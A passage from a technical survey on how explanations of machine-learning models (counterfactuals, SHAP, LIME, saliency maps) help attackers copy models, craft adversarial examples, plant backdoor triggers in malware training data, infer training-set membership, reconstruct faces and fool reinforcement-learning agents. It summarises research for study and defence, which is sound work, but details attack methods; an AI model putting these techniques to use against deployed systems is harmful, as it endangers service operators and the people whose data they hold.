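for large n, where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of features. With two features, doubling the counterfactuals cuts the error to a quarter. With ten features, halving the error takes about 23 times as many. In their experiments the error fell faster than this, so the formula is a cautious guide.

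A neural network built from ReLU units can have a boundary with dents, but the boundary consists of flat pieces, and one exact counterfactual on a piece reveals that piece. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into cells so small that the boundary is flat inside almost all of them. The attacker succeeds if at least one counterfactual lands in each of the k cells that the boundary crosses. For n random queries, the probability of this is at least

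1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

where v is the share of the input space whose counterfactuals land in the hardest cell to hit. If the boundary crosses 100 cells and v is 1%, then 1,000 queries succeed with a probability of at least 99.6%. If v is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 10,000 queries for a similar guarantee. A more convoluted boundary crosses more cells and makes some of them harder to hit. Nobody can yet calculate k and v for a real network, so the formula explains why complicated networks are harder to copy but doesn't predict how many queries one will take.

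### Exact copies of decision trees and forests

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above £40,000, each comparing one feature with a threshold. The thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and everyone in the same box gets the same decision. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) use this structure to copy a tree's decisions exactly.

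The Tree Reconstruction Attack starts by treating the whole input space as one box. It sends the point at the centre and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside the box. In one example, the box is a square with sides from 0 to 1, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the tree must have a threshold at 0.4 on that feature. The attack cuts the square in two there and repeats the process in each part. In the upper part, it finds a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature. When the service reports that a box contains no counterfactual, every point in that box gets the same decision, so the attack moves on to the next box. The copy is complete when no boxes remain.

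The attack therefore needs more from the service than an ordinary counterfactual. The attacker must be able to restrict the search to a chosen box, and the service must be right whenever it reports that the box contains no counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues assume that the service returns the closest counterfactual in the box. Oksuz and colleagues describe the requirement as a "locally optimal" counterfactual, meaning one that no small adjustment can bring closer. This weaker condition is enough to find a threshold, because a feature that was moved no further than necessary must have landed on one. Otherwise, the service could have moved it slightly less.

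A random forest takes a vote among many trees, but its decisions also divide the input space into boxes, so the same attack works. On COMPAS, Khouna and colleagues copied forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly with an average of 74 to 148 queries. The largest forest, which took 148, had 9,151 nodes (the questions and final answers in its trees). This version of COMPAS has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, which limits how many boxes a forest can create.

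The attacks of Aïvodji and Wang, with 3,000 queries each, reached 98% to 100% agreement on these forests but couldn't guarantee an exact copy. Khouna and colleagues chose 3,000 in advance to give the copies time to settle, so the number doesn't show how many queries the older attacks need. The new attack also reached higher agreement than the older ones after the same number of queries, which is a better comparison.

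PathFinding, the earlier exact attack on single trees, relies on branch identifiers instead of counterfactuals. It usually took orders of magnitude more queries than the new attack. The new attack's advantage was smaller for large trees on the two datasets with the most features after preparation, Adult Income (41) and a set of student records (43).

In the worst case, each additional feature multiplies the number of queries needed. Khouna and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 241 queries for a tree with ten thresholds on each of two features, and 322,101 for a tree with ten thresholds on each of five. Someone who already knew the five-feature tree might need only 101 queries to confirm it. Khouna and colleagues also proved that no attack that divides the input space in this way can have a lower worst-case total, whichever point in the box it sends.

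### Approximate counterfactuals and larger models

The exact attacks need the nearest counterfactual, but services often use faster search methods that don't guarantee finding it. In an example from Aïvodji and colleagues, the model predicted that a 33-year-old woman earned no more than $50,000. The counterfactual was someone with a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and a working week one hour shorter, which is unlikely to be the smallest change that would have worked.

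For a linear model, even a small error in the counterfactual leads the attacker to the wrong rule. If the service in the first example returned (2.2, 1.3) instead of (2, 1), the attacker would infer the rule 2.2x₁ + 1.3x₂ ≥ 6.53. This copy refuses (2.5, 0.5), which the real model approves with a score of 5.5. Otto and colleagues also assume that every feature can take any value, so their results don't cover categories such as occupation or services that bar some changes.

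Attackers who train a copy depend less on exact answers. Khouna and colleagues found that the attacks of Aïvodji and Wang often worked better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. Dissanayake and Dutta compared six kinds of counterfactual on HELOC. With 200 queries, the copy agreed with the original model on 95% or 96% of the test data for five of them, including counterfactuals that change few features, leave fixed features unchanged or leave a safety margin. Agreement was 82% for the sixth, which uses a neural network to generate realistic applicants. A service can also deliberately make its counterfactuals less exact, for instance by adding noise to protect privacy.

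There is much less evidence for large models. The neural networks in these experiments had at most a few hundred hidden units, and their inputs were tables with at most a few dozen features. Dissanayake and Dutta found that targets whose output changes gradually were easier to copy, which suggests that a deep network with a very irregular boundary would be harder to copy. Their formula for smooth regions gives an attacker no useful guarantee for photographs, because the number of counterfactuals needed to halve the error doubles with every two input numbers added, and a colour photograph can have 150,528. An attacker might still do far better than the formula guarantees, but nobody seems to have tried. In Oksuz and colleagues' survey, every extraction study that uses counterfactuals works with tables, including one on security classifiers.

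## Do explanations make a classifier easier to fool?

An attacker with a copy of a model can test altered inputs on it in private. Explanations can also help the attacker more directly, by showing which changes to an input would alter the decision. A counterfactual gives such a change outright, while saliency maps and feature scores only show where to look for one.

### The same counterfactual, used honestly and dishonestly

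Suppose again that the lender would have approved the applicant at an income of £45,000. The explanation is meant to help an applicant who gets a raise to £45,000 and applies again, but the model receives the same numbers from one who still earns £30,000 and enters £45,000 on the form. This false application is an adversarial example, and if nobody checks the income, the model approves a loan it should have refused.

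The search that Wachter and colleagues use to find counterfactuals can also produce adversarial examples, because it looks for a nearby input that gets the desired decision, whether or not that decision is right. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) therefore distinguishes the two by requiring only adversarial examples to be misclassified. Counterfactuals should also be as close to the original input as possible, while adversarial examples only have to be close enough for the deception to work.

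In Freiesleben's loan example, the counterfactual is that the applicant would get the loan if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one loan fewer. The adversarial example is an application that lists two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. So the danger of releasing a counterfactual depends on which features it includes. A lender can verify income by asking for payslips, but if the counterfactual includes a feature the lender never verifies, the applicant has a complete attack after one query.

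With images, people can usually see the difference between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. A counterfactual for a handwritten 5 might add the lower-left line that makes it a 6, and people would also read it as a 6. An adversarial example might scatter dots around a 0 so that the model classifies it as a 5 while people still see a 0. Freiesleben imagines a postal service that pays senders €5 for every letter it misdirects, and only the adversarial example would earn a sender that payment.

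Security software is more exposed than a lender's model, because attackers write the files or network traffic it inspects and can change many of the features. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021), in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity*, used counterfactuals against security classifiers.

### Deriving one from the other by logic

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proved an exact link between counterexamples and a very strong kind of explanation, which it calls an "absolute explanation". An absolute explanation is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a decision whatever the values of the other features, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different decision.

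Their running example is a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. It has two absolute explanations for predicting that the customer will wait:

- The restaurant has some diners, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.
- It is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

To change the prediction, an attacker has to contradict at least one condition in each explanation. A wait of over 60 minutes contradicts both explanations. Otherwise, the attacker can make the restaurant empty or full, which contradicts the first explanation, and choose either a weekday or a top-band price, which contradicts the second. These are the model's only three counterexamples.

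Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for any model that gives one definite prediction per input, every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one feature, and anyone with the complete set of either can calculate the other. An attacker can then fool the model about a particular customer by picking the counterexample that needs the smallest change and leaving the customer's other features as they are. In the proof, an adversarial example is any nearest input with a different prediction, even if the new prediction is right, so the result also covers honest counterfactuals.

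The theorem doesn't apply to common explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which describe one decision and guarantee nothing about other inputs. A service is also unlikely to publish every absolute explanation of its model. But even one would narrow an attacker's search, because any input that meets all its conditions gets the same decision. The attacker would know to change at least one of the features in those conditions.

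### Estimating a gradient from answers alone

Attacks on image classifiers usually change many pixels slightly, and the gradient shows which way to move each one. An attacker who can't see the gradient can estimate it by adding a small random pattern to the image, subtracting the same pattern from the original, and comparing the model's two scores. If adding the pattern raises the score, the gradient points partly in that direction. The attacker repeats this with B random patterns u and averages the results:

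estimated gradient = average of [ (f(x + δu) − f(x − δu)) / 2δ ] × u

Here δ is the size of the change. The attacker then moves the image a small step against the estimated gradient of the correct class's score and repeats the process. If the service returns only a label, the attacker instead moves along the decision boundary, recording which random changes keep the image on the desired side.

This takes many queries because most random patterns have little to do with the gradient. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) calculates the variance of the gradient estimate, which measures how much it would differ from one set of random patterns to another. For an image of n numbers and a set of B patterns, the variance is (n + 1)/B times the squared length of the true gradient. With 150,528 numbers and 1,000 patterns,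 it is about 150 times the squared length, so the estimate is mostly noise. It can still be useful, because an attacker only needs to change the image in roughly the right direction.

Feature scores can reduce n, the number of inputs an attacker has to vary. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, and an explanation correctly shows that only five affect the score near this point. An attacker who varies only those five needs only about one-seventeenth as many patterns to get the same variance, since n + 1 falls from 101 to 6.

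### How much saliency maps help

Quan and colleagues designed three attacks for different kinds of explanation. The simplest mixes the explanation e into each random pattern:

u = √λ × (random pattern) + √(1 − λ) × e

When λ is 1, the attacker ignores the explanation. Lowering λ reduces the variance of the attacker's gradient estimate, and at 0 the attacker tests only the direction that the explanation gives. But if that direction differs from the gradient's, lowering λ also biases the estimate, so the attacker consistently gets the wrong direction.

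The second attack applies when the service has removed the plus and minus signs from the explanation's scores. It makes larger random changes to the pixels with high scores. In the third, the attacker trains a copy of the model to match the target's predictions and explanations, then uses the copy's gradients to attack the target. To do this, the attacker must know which explanation method the service uses.

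The attacks targeted ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and started from 100 images that it classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded within a given number of queries. The row without signs is for the second attack, and the three rows above it are for the first.

| Explanation released | Probabilities, 1,000 queries | Probabilities, 8,000 queries | Label only, 1,000 queries | Label only, 8,000 queries |
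|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 20% | 1.7% | 18.6% |
| Raw gradient | 76.7% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 100% |
| SmoothGrad | 26.7% | 26.7% | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.8% | 76.3% |
| Gradient without signs | 10.0% | 46.7% | 1.7% | 55.9% |

The rates in the two halves of the table are not comparable because the attacker's goal and the size of the allowed change both differed. An attacker who saw probabilities could cause any wrong answer but could make only a small change to the image. An attacker who saw only labels had to produce a specific wrong answer but could make a change ten times as large.

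Quan and colleagues report that, overall, raw gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients cut the queries needed for the same success rate roughly tenfold. In the table, however, when the service returned probabilities, the success rate of the simplest attack with SmoothGrad or integrated gradients levelled off at about a quarter of images, which Quan and colleagues attribute to bias. Training a copy of the classifier on the SmoothGrad explanations instead raised the success rate to 60% after 1,000 queries.

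The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show absolute values, without signs. Removing the signs left the attacker with little or no advantage at 1,000 queries, but a large one by 8,000. Quan and colleagues estimate that unsigned maps reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by a factor of three to five when the service returns probabilities, and by a factor of about two when it returns only a label.

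Explanations that are less like gradients helped attackers less. Grad-CAM produces coarse heat maps, and guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation to give a cleaner picture. With either one, the simplest attack worked worse than it did with no explanation. But an attacker who used these explanations to train a copy of the classifier needed only a third to half as many queries as one without explanations. LIME gave only a limited improvement.

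Lower variance explains only part of these savings. The experiments used λ = 0.9, for which the formula gives a fall in variance of about 19%, far too little for a tenfold saving. The derivation assumes random patterns that, for a photograph of 150,528 numbers, would be nearly 400 times as large as the explanation. With smaller random patterns, the explanation would have much more influence, which may be why the attack did better than the formula implies.

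An attacker could also use gradients from other models instead of a released explanation. Quan and colleagues compared their attacks with an earlier one that uses gradients from five other image networks. In the label-only setting, the earlier attack succeeded on 39% of images after 8,000 queries, about twice the rate without any gradients but well below the 100% reached with the target's own gradient. So for this network, the other models' gradients were not a full substitute for the released one. Quan and colleagues nevertheless say that their attacks need more work before they are practical.

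### Using feature scores to repair an attack

An attacker can also use the signs of feature scores to improve an adversarial example made by another method. *EG-Booster* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) starts with an image altered by a standard attack and computes SHAP scores for the original image.

EG-Booster first restores the pixels with negative scores. These pixels already count against the correct answer, so changing them is unlikely to help the attack. If the attack had already succeeded, EG-Booster keeps any change whose removal would make the model answer correctly again. If the model still gives the correct answer after this step, EG-Booster alters pixels with positive scores until the model fails or the total change reaches its limit.

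Amich and Eshete tried this with seven standard attacks. On a small network for MNIST digits, the average success rate rose by 28.78 percentage points. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel in a single step, rose from 28.20% to 89.71%. The strongest attacks had little room to improve, and one attack's rate rose only from 99.14% to 99.72%. The average gain was about 6 points on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 5 on one trained to resist adversarial examples. On both CIFAR-10 networks, the repaired attacks also changed 36% to 52% fewer input values on average.

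Four of the seven attacks assume full access to the model, and an attacker with that access can compute explanations even if the service doesn't release them. HopSkipJump, which needs only labels, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's answers, are closest to an outsider's position. EG-Booster raised the success rate of HopSkipJump from 14.04% to 28.87% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and that of SPSA from 10.80% to 23.46% on the defended one.

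These results show that SHAP scores are useful to an attacker, but they don't measure how much risk a service adds by releasing the scores. Amich and Eshete built EG-Booster for developers to test models before deployment, and it computes the scores itself. It also queries the model repeatedly as it restores and alters pixels, which gives it extra attempts that the original attacks don't get. Some of the improvement may come from those attempts rather than the scores.

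EG-Booster uses only the sign of each score, so rounding the scores would do little to stop it. In Amich and Eshete's tests, SHAP's top ten features varied from run to run, but the attack outcomes were almost identical.

Amich and Eshete had already tried the idea on malware in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021). Choosing features by their explanations lowered the attacked models' accuracy by a further 13.4% on average. On the CuckooTrace dataset, almost every model failed completely. Its features were binary, so one change was enough to flip a feature that supported the correct answer.

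### Planting a trigger in the training data

All of these attacks alter the input to a trained model, whereas poisoning changes the model itself by tampering with its training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger, so that the model gives the attacker's preferred answer whenever the trigger appears.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used SHAP to choose which features of a file should carry the trigger. They targeted classifiers that judge a file by its static features, which software can read without running the file. SHAP scores show which of these features the classifier relies on, and so where a trigger is likely to influence what it learns.

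The attacker has to get files into the training set, and access to an explanation service doesn't let them do that. Security companies make it easier by collecting samples from outsiders. Northeastern University's lecture slides on the attack, *Poisoning static malware classification*, describe crowdsourced threat feeds as an ideal source of training data because malware is varied and plentiful. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker doesn't need to control how the company labels the files. Withholding explanations would give a company that collects samples this way limited protection, since attackers can often derive SHAP scores themselves.

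## What private data can explanations reveal?

Explanations can expose private data about the people whose records trained the model, such as a lender's past borrowers, and about the people whose cases are being explained, such as current applicants. Stopping the model from memorising past borrowers' records doesn't protect applicants, because their explanations depend on their own data.

### Explanations vary less for training records

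In membership inference, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations give the answer away. Their attacker sends the record to the service, receives a gradient e, and calculates how widely its n slopes spread around their mean ē:

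Var(e) = (e₁ − ē)² + (e₂ − ē)² + … + (eₙ − ē)²

For example, the slopes (0.1, −0.1, 0) give 0.02, and (2, −2, 0) give 8. If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. This can work because training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary, a small change in the input hardly affects the output, so the slopes are small. New records are more likely to lie near the boundary, where the slopes are large. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains "shadow models" on similar data and sees which threshold works best on them.

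Half of the records in the tests were in the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on Purchase, a set of shopping histories with 600 features, and on Texas, a set of hospital stays with 6,170. No attack beat guessing on Adult Income or a set of diabetic patients' records, with or without explanations. The Adult Income model was 85% accurate on both its training records and new ones, so it had memorised little, while the Texas model's accuracy fell from 98% on training records to 52% on new ones. But memorisation alone wasn't enough for the attack to work. It failed on a CIFAR-100 model whose accuracy fell from 97% to 29%, because gradients vary so much from one image to another.

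Explanations didn't help an attacker who could already calculate the model's loss, which measures its error on a record. Calculating the loss requires the correct answer and the model's probabilities, so explanations matter more when a service returns only a label.

### Distance to the counterfactual

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, used counterfactuals to guess whether a person was in a model's training data. If training pushes the decision boundary away from past borrowers, a past borrower whom the model refuses should need a larger change to get approved. The attacker measures the distance between the refused application and its counterfactual, and treats a large distance as a sign that the person was in the data. The attack needs one explanation per person.

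Some people's records are far from the model's decision boundary whether or not the model trained on them. A second version of the attack accounts for this by training shadow models without the person's record and finding a counterfactual from each. The attacker then checks whether the record's distance to the real model's counterfactual is unusual compared with its distances to the shadow models' counterfactuals.

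Pawelczyk and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.679, on the HELOC home-equity data. On Adult Income and a set of diabetic patients' records, every version of the attack scored between 0.497 and 0.510. These datasets have at most 42 features, and the attack worked better on artificial data with thousands of features.

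In the best HELOC result, the signal was reversed, and members were closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were to theirs. The service made these counterfactuals with CCHVAE, which uses a neural network to generate realistic applicants. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such networks tend to produce records close to the ones they trained on. If so, the leak came from the software that generates explanations, and an attacker who assumed that members are always further away would have missed it.

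### Why a few confident identifications matter

An attack can be dangerous even if its overall accuracy is close to chance. At a strict threshold, the best HELOC attack correctly flagged 5.13% of members (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flagged 1% of non-members (its false-positive rate). Given 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so anyone it flagged would have an 84% chance of being a member. Yet its accuracy over all 2,000 people would be only 52%. An attack with a 52% chance of being right about each person would have the same accuracy but couldn't identify anyone with confidence.

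A membership-inference attack can have an AUC near chance and still beat guessing at a low false-positive rate. When the service found HELOC counterfactuals by random search, the shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.503, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it identified 3.72% of training-set members, nearly four times as many as guessing would.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when members are rare. If only 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, the best HELOC attack would correctly flag about 5 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting results at false-positive rates of 0.1% or lower where there is enough data.

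Their survey describes an attack by Liu and colleagues that does well by this measure. The attacker uses an explanation to rank an image's pixels by relevance, alters the most or least relevant regions, and records how the model's confidence falls. This drop follows a different pattern for training images than for new ones. On CIFAR-100, the attack's AUC ranged from about 0.915 to 0.931 across seven explanation methods. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images, which is 22 to 37 times the rate from guessing.

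Explanations account for only part of this success. The attack also queries the model with many altered versions of each image. Liu and colleagues tested a version that divided images into segments and altered them without using an explanation, and this version also improved substantially on older attacks.

### One explanation per person

The most recent of these attacks needs neither shadow models nor repeated queries about the same person. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary from a single explanation. LIME fits a linear model g around the record, and the attack treats the points where g equals 0.5 as the boundary. The distance is then

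|g(x) − 0.5| / ‖e‖

where ‖e‖ is the length of the list of weights. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4, the length is 0.5, so a record that g scores at 0.9 is 0.8 away from the boundary. The calculation needs all of the weights and the constant term, so a short list of the most important features wouldn't be enough. For counterfactuals, the attacker uses the distance between the record and its counterfactual.

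The attacker also needs a few dozen records already known to be inside or outside the training set, perhaps from a leak or from contributing data to a shared model. The attacker uses these records to set the threshold and to learn whether members tend to be nearer to the boundary or further away than non-members.

The table shows the share of correct guesses, where chance is 50%. The Location dataset has 5,010 records with 446 features each. The last two rows show attacks that don't use explanations. One counts a record as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. The other, by Choquette-Choo and colleagues, measures how much a record can change before the model's label for it changes.

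| Information used | Queries per person | Purchase | Location | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 85.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% |
| Counterfactual, from a similar real record (NICE) | 1 | 84.8% | 74.0% | 62.7% |
| Counterfactual, by Wachter and colleagues' method | 1 | 92.1% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Counterfactual, by random search (Growing Spheres) | 1 | 95.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Whether the label is correct | 1 | 69.2% | 66.1% | 65.2% |
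| Labels of altered copies | 10,000 | 87.4% | 89.2% | 80.3% |

On Texas, checking whether the model's label was correct worked better than using LIME or NICE, although the attacker must know the right answer. The 10,000-query attack did better than every explanation-based attack on Location and about as well as the best one on Texas. This comparison is rough because the 10,000-query attack's figures come from earlier work, but it suggests that explanations here mainly save the attacker queries. On Adult Income, the counterfactual attacks were right 49% to 51% of the time.

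Even a missing explanation can help reveal whether a record was in the training data. On the Texas dataset, Growing Spheres found a counterfactual for 95.9% of records outside the training data but only 78.4% of those in it, probably because the training records were further from the decision boundary and the search reached its limit before crossing it.

On images, the attack was right 65.5% to 84.3% of the time. It was most accurate on CIFAR-10 with DiVE, which uses a generative network to make counterfactuals. Members were closer to their counterfactuals, as with CCHVAE. Hamdache and colleagues had trained DiVE's network on the classifier's own training images, so some of the leak may have come from that network.

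Shokri and colleagues' method found no useful signal in LIME explanations on Purchase or Texas because it used the variance of the weights rather than the distance to the boundary. The failure of one attack is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is safe. Hamdache and colleagues don't report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so their results don't show how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

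### Explanations that contain training records

Some explanations reveal training data directly. DiCE, a package for generating counterfactuals, has an option to choose them only from the training records, which makes them realistic. A refused loan applicant may then receive a past borrower's record as an example of a successful application. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) studied seven kinds of explanation that reveal at least one unprocessed value from the training data. All seven allowed membership inference, and four allowed an attacker to extract training data.

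Shokri and colleagues studied explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a decision. When the model is queried with a training record, the explanation often includes that record, which confirms that it was in the training set. The researchers recovered almost the entire training set when the data had many features, by choosing queries that avoided records they had already found. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so the records of minorities were more likely to be exposed.

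### Recovering an applicant's data from Shapley values

An applicant's feature scores can reveal the application, even if the report leaves out the original data. In the loan example, an attacker who knows that each £1,000 of income is worth 2 points and that the average income is £40,000 can work out from an income score of −20 that the applicant earns £30,000. The same calculation works for the other features of a linear model if the features are independent. The attacker can find all the weights and averages by submitting two applications that differ in every feature. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Toma and Kikuchi showed that recovery is exact for linear regression if the service returns exact Shapley values. A feature with zero weight can't be recovered, because its score is always zero.

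For more complicated models, Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, approximate the model as a sum of separate curves, one per feature, so that each Shapley value depends only on its own feature. If a feature's curve rises or falls steadily, similar Shapley values come from similar feature values. The attacker sends random records to the service, finds the ones whose Shapley values for a feature are closest to the victim's, and averages their feature values to estimate the victim's. If those feature values are too spread out, the attacker skips that feature.

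With 100 queries, this attack recovered between 28% and 95% of features, depending on the dataset and model, with an average error of about 14% of a feature's range. An attacker who has similar real records can instead train a neural network to turn Shapley values back into inputs. This recovers every feature, with an average error of about 10% using 100 queries. On Adult Income, the error was 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for random guesses from the same data. The same attack on LIME scores had an error of 18.8%, hardly better than guessing.

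The features that matter most to the model are usually the easiest to recover. On a set of credit-card records, the recovery error ranged from about 5% for some influential features to 28% for one with little influence.

Luo and colleagues ran these attacks on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and on a local copy of IBM's explanation toolkit. The explanation software was commercial, but the researchers trained the models themselves, using public datasets. The attacks worked on Google's service even though it only approximates Shapley values, which adds noise. Dropout, a training technique that reduces memorisation, generally made the attacks more accurate because it gave the model a smoother decision boundary.

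Explanations can also reveal facts that aren't in the application. Oksuz and colleagues report that Duddu and Boutet inferred sensitive attributes such as race and sex from feature scores, even when the model never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them. Across four datasets, explanations were more useful than predictions for inferring these attributes.

### Reconstructing a face from a saliency map

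A saliency map can reveal what the original image looked like because it shows where the parts important to the prediction are. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues consider a service that judges people's emotions from photographs, for example to monitor students or drivers. The attacker wants to identify the people in the photographs but has only the service's predictions and saliency maps, obtained from a data breach or social media.

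The attacker first sends other photographs to the service and trains a neural network to reconstruct each one from the prediction and saliency map the service returns. The network then reconstructs the photographs behind the stolen explanations. Given only the probabilities of six emotions, the network produced poor images that looked similar for different people. Saliency maps improved the reconstructions significantly, and several maps per photograph improved them further. Zhao and colleagues designed one version of the network to preserve the map's two-dimensional layout, which is lost if the map is converted to a list of numbers.

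They also attacked a service that releases no explanations. The attacker trains a separate emotion classifier, generates saliency maps from it, and trains another network to guess a photograph's map from the service's prediction alone. The attack did nearly as well with these guessed maps as with real ones. A guessed map contains no information about the person beyond what is in the prediction, so the improvement over using the prediction alone must come from what the networks learned from the attacker's own photographs. Withholding saliency maps would therefore do little to protect this service's users if it still released detailed probabilities.

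## Can explanations show an attacker how to alter what an agent sees?

An agent chooses its actions based on its observations, so an attacker can make it act badly by altering those observations, without changing its surroundings. For example, if a lorry has stopped in front of a self-driving car, an attacker could alter the camera image before it reaches the driving software so that the lane looks clear, and the car would keep driving.

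At each step t, the world is in state sₜ, the agent receives an observation oₜ, and the attacker adds an alteration δₜ. Adapting a formula from Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, the attacker wants to minimise

Σₜ r(sₜ, π(oₜ + δₜ)), with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ L at every step

Here π is the agent's policy, r is the reward, and L limits the size of each alteration to keep it hard to notice. The agent chooses its action from the altered view, but its reward depends on the real state. Fooling an image classifier once counts as a success, but a wrong action helps this attacker only if it lowers the agent's reward, so the timing of the alterations also matters.

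Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were among the first to try this on trained agents. They had the agents' weights and used the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(∇J)

The method changes every pixel's brightness by ε, up or down, whichever raises J, a loss that grows as the agent becomes less likely to choose its preferred action. On four Atari games, with brightness running from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more.

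That change is too small to survive in an ordinary image file, which has 256 brightness levels about 0.004 apart. The attacker therefore has to alter the pixel values after the image has reached the agent's software, which requires having already broken into part of the system. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) likewise alters frames that the software has already shrunk and converted to greyscale.

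Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in a few pixels. This version ranks the pixels by the size of their slopes and turns the highest-ranked ones fully black or white until it reaches that total. The agent's input had 28,224 numbers (four frames of 84 by 84 pixels), so an ε of 0.001 was enough to turn about 28 of them from black to white. In the game Pong, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one. For the same ε, this version lowered scores the most.

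A gradient saliency map ranks pixels by how strongly a small change to each one would affect the model's output. An attacker with a published map would know which pixels to change first, but would have to find out by trial whether to brighten or darken them.

### How a saliency map narrows the search

Saliency maps for agents often come from blurring instead of gradients. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small area of the frame and measure how much the agent's scores for its possible actions change:

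S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original frame, I′ is the same frame blurred around the point (i, j), and π here is the list of scores. If blurring the ball changes the scores a lot, the ball shows up brightly on the map. The researchers did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred copies for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Other methods black out parts of the frame or apply LIME, but the ones compared in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) all feed altered frames to the agent and compare its outputs. An attacker who can do the same can make a map without anyone releasing one.

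An attacker who can't do this could learn a lot from a released map. If the map highlights two patches of 25 pixels each, the attacker can ignore the other 6,350 pixels in the frame. For an agent that reads sensors, the map might single out the distance to the car ahead. But the map doesn't show what values to give the highlighted inputs. It also doesn't show that changing them would change the action, because the scores of all the actions can move a lot while the same one still scores highest.

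In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to predict an expert's moves, and coded the expert's choice as a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen. Control agents got random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but saliency maps showed that the first group relied on the hints. Of 31 students who saw the maps, about two-thirds correctly identified the hint pixels as the first group's main source of information. An attacker with these maps could probably have steered those agents by changing the hints, and couldn't have learned this from watching them play. The researchers used the maps to detect flawed agents and didn't try to steer one.

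### Fooling an agent with one pixel

Qu and colleagues showed that attackers can find a few vulnerable pixels without any explanation. Their attacker sends frames to the agent and sees the probability it gives each action. For each trial alteration, the attacker calculates

D = (highest probability of any other action) − (probability of the original action)

If the agent gives its original action a probability of 0.5 and the next best 0.3, D is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Once D is above zero, an agent that always takes its most probable action will choose a different one. A genetic algorithm searches for an alteration that raises D above zero by keeping the best candidates, combining them and making random changes.

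The attack altered only frames in which the agent was more confident than average in its action. In Breakout, where the agent bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, changing one pixel per attacked frame cut the reward by more than half for agents trained by four different methods. In Qbert, changing two pixels cut one agent's score from 10,000 to zero. In most of the six games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to defeat the agents almost completely.

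An 84-by-84-pixel frame with 256 brightness levels allows about 1.8 million one-pixel changes, yet the algorithm tried at most 400 alterations per frame. It often needed fewer when it started from the alteration that had worked on the previous attacked frame, which sometimes worked again unchanged. A saliency map could therefore save this attacker at most a few hundred queries per frame, although it might also help on frames where 400 tries aren't enough. It would be more useful to an attacker who can't see the probabilities or can't send the agent test frames.

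### Altering one team member's readings

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) used saliency to attack a team of five agents that fight together in the strategy game StarCraft II. They altered the observations of one member. Each observation consisted of 96 readings between −1 and 1, such as the unit's health.

The attack first works out which wrong action to aim for. It trains a second policy, by reinforcement learning, to choose actions for the victim that minimise the whole team's reward. It then alters the victim's readings until the victim chooses that action. To decide which readings to alter, it gives each pair a saliency score:

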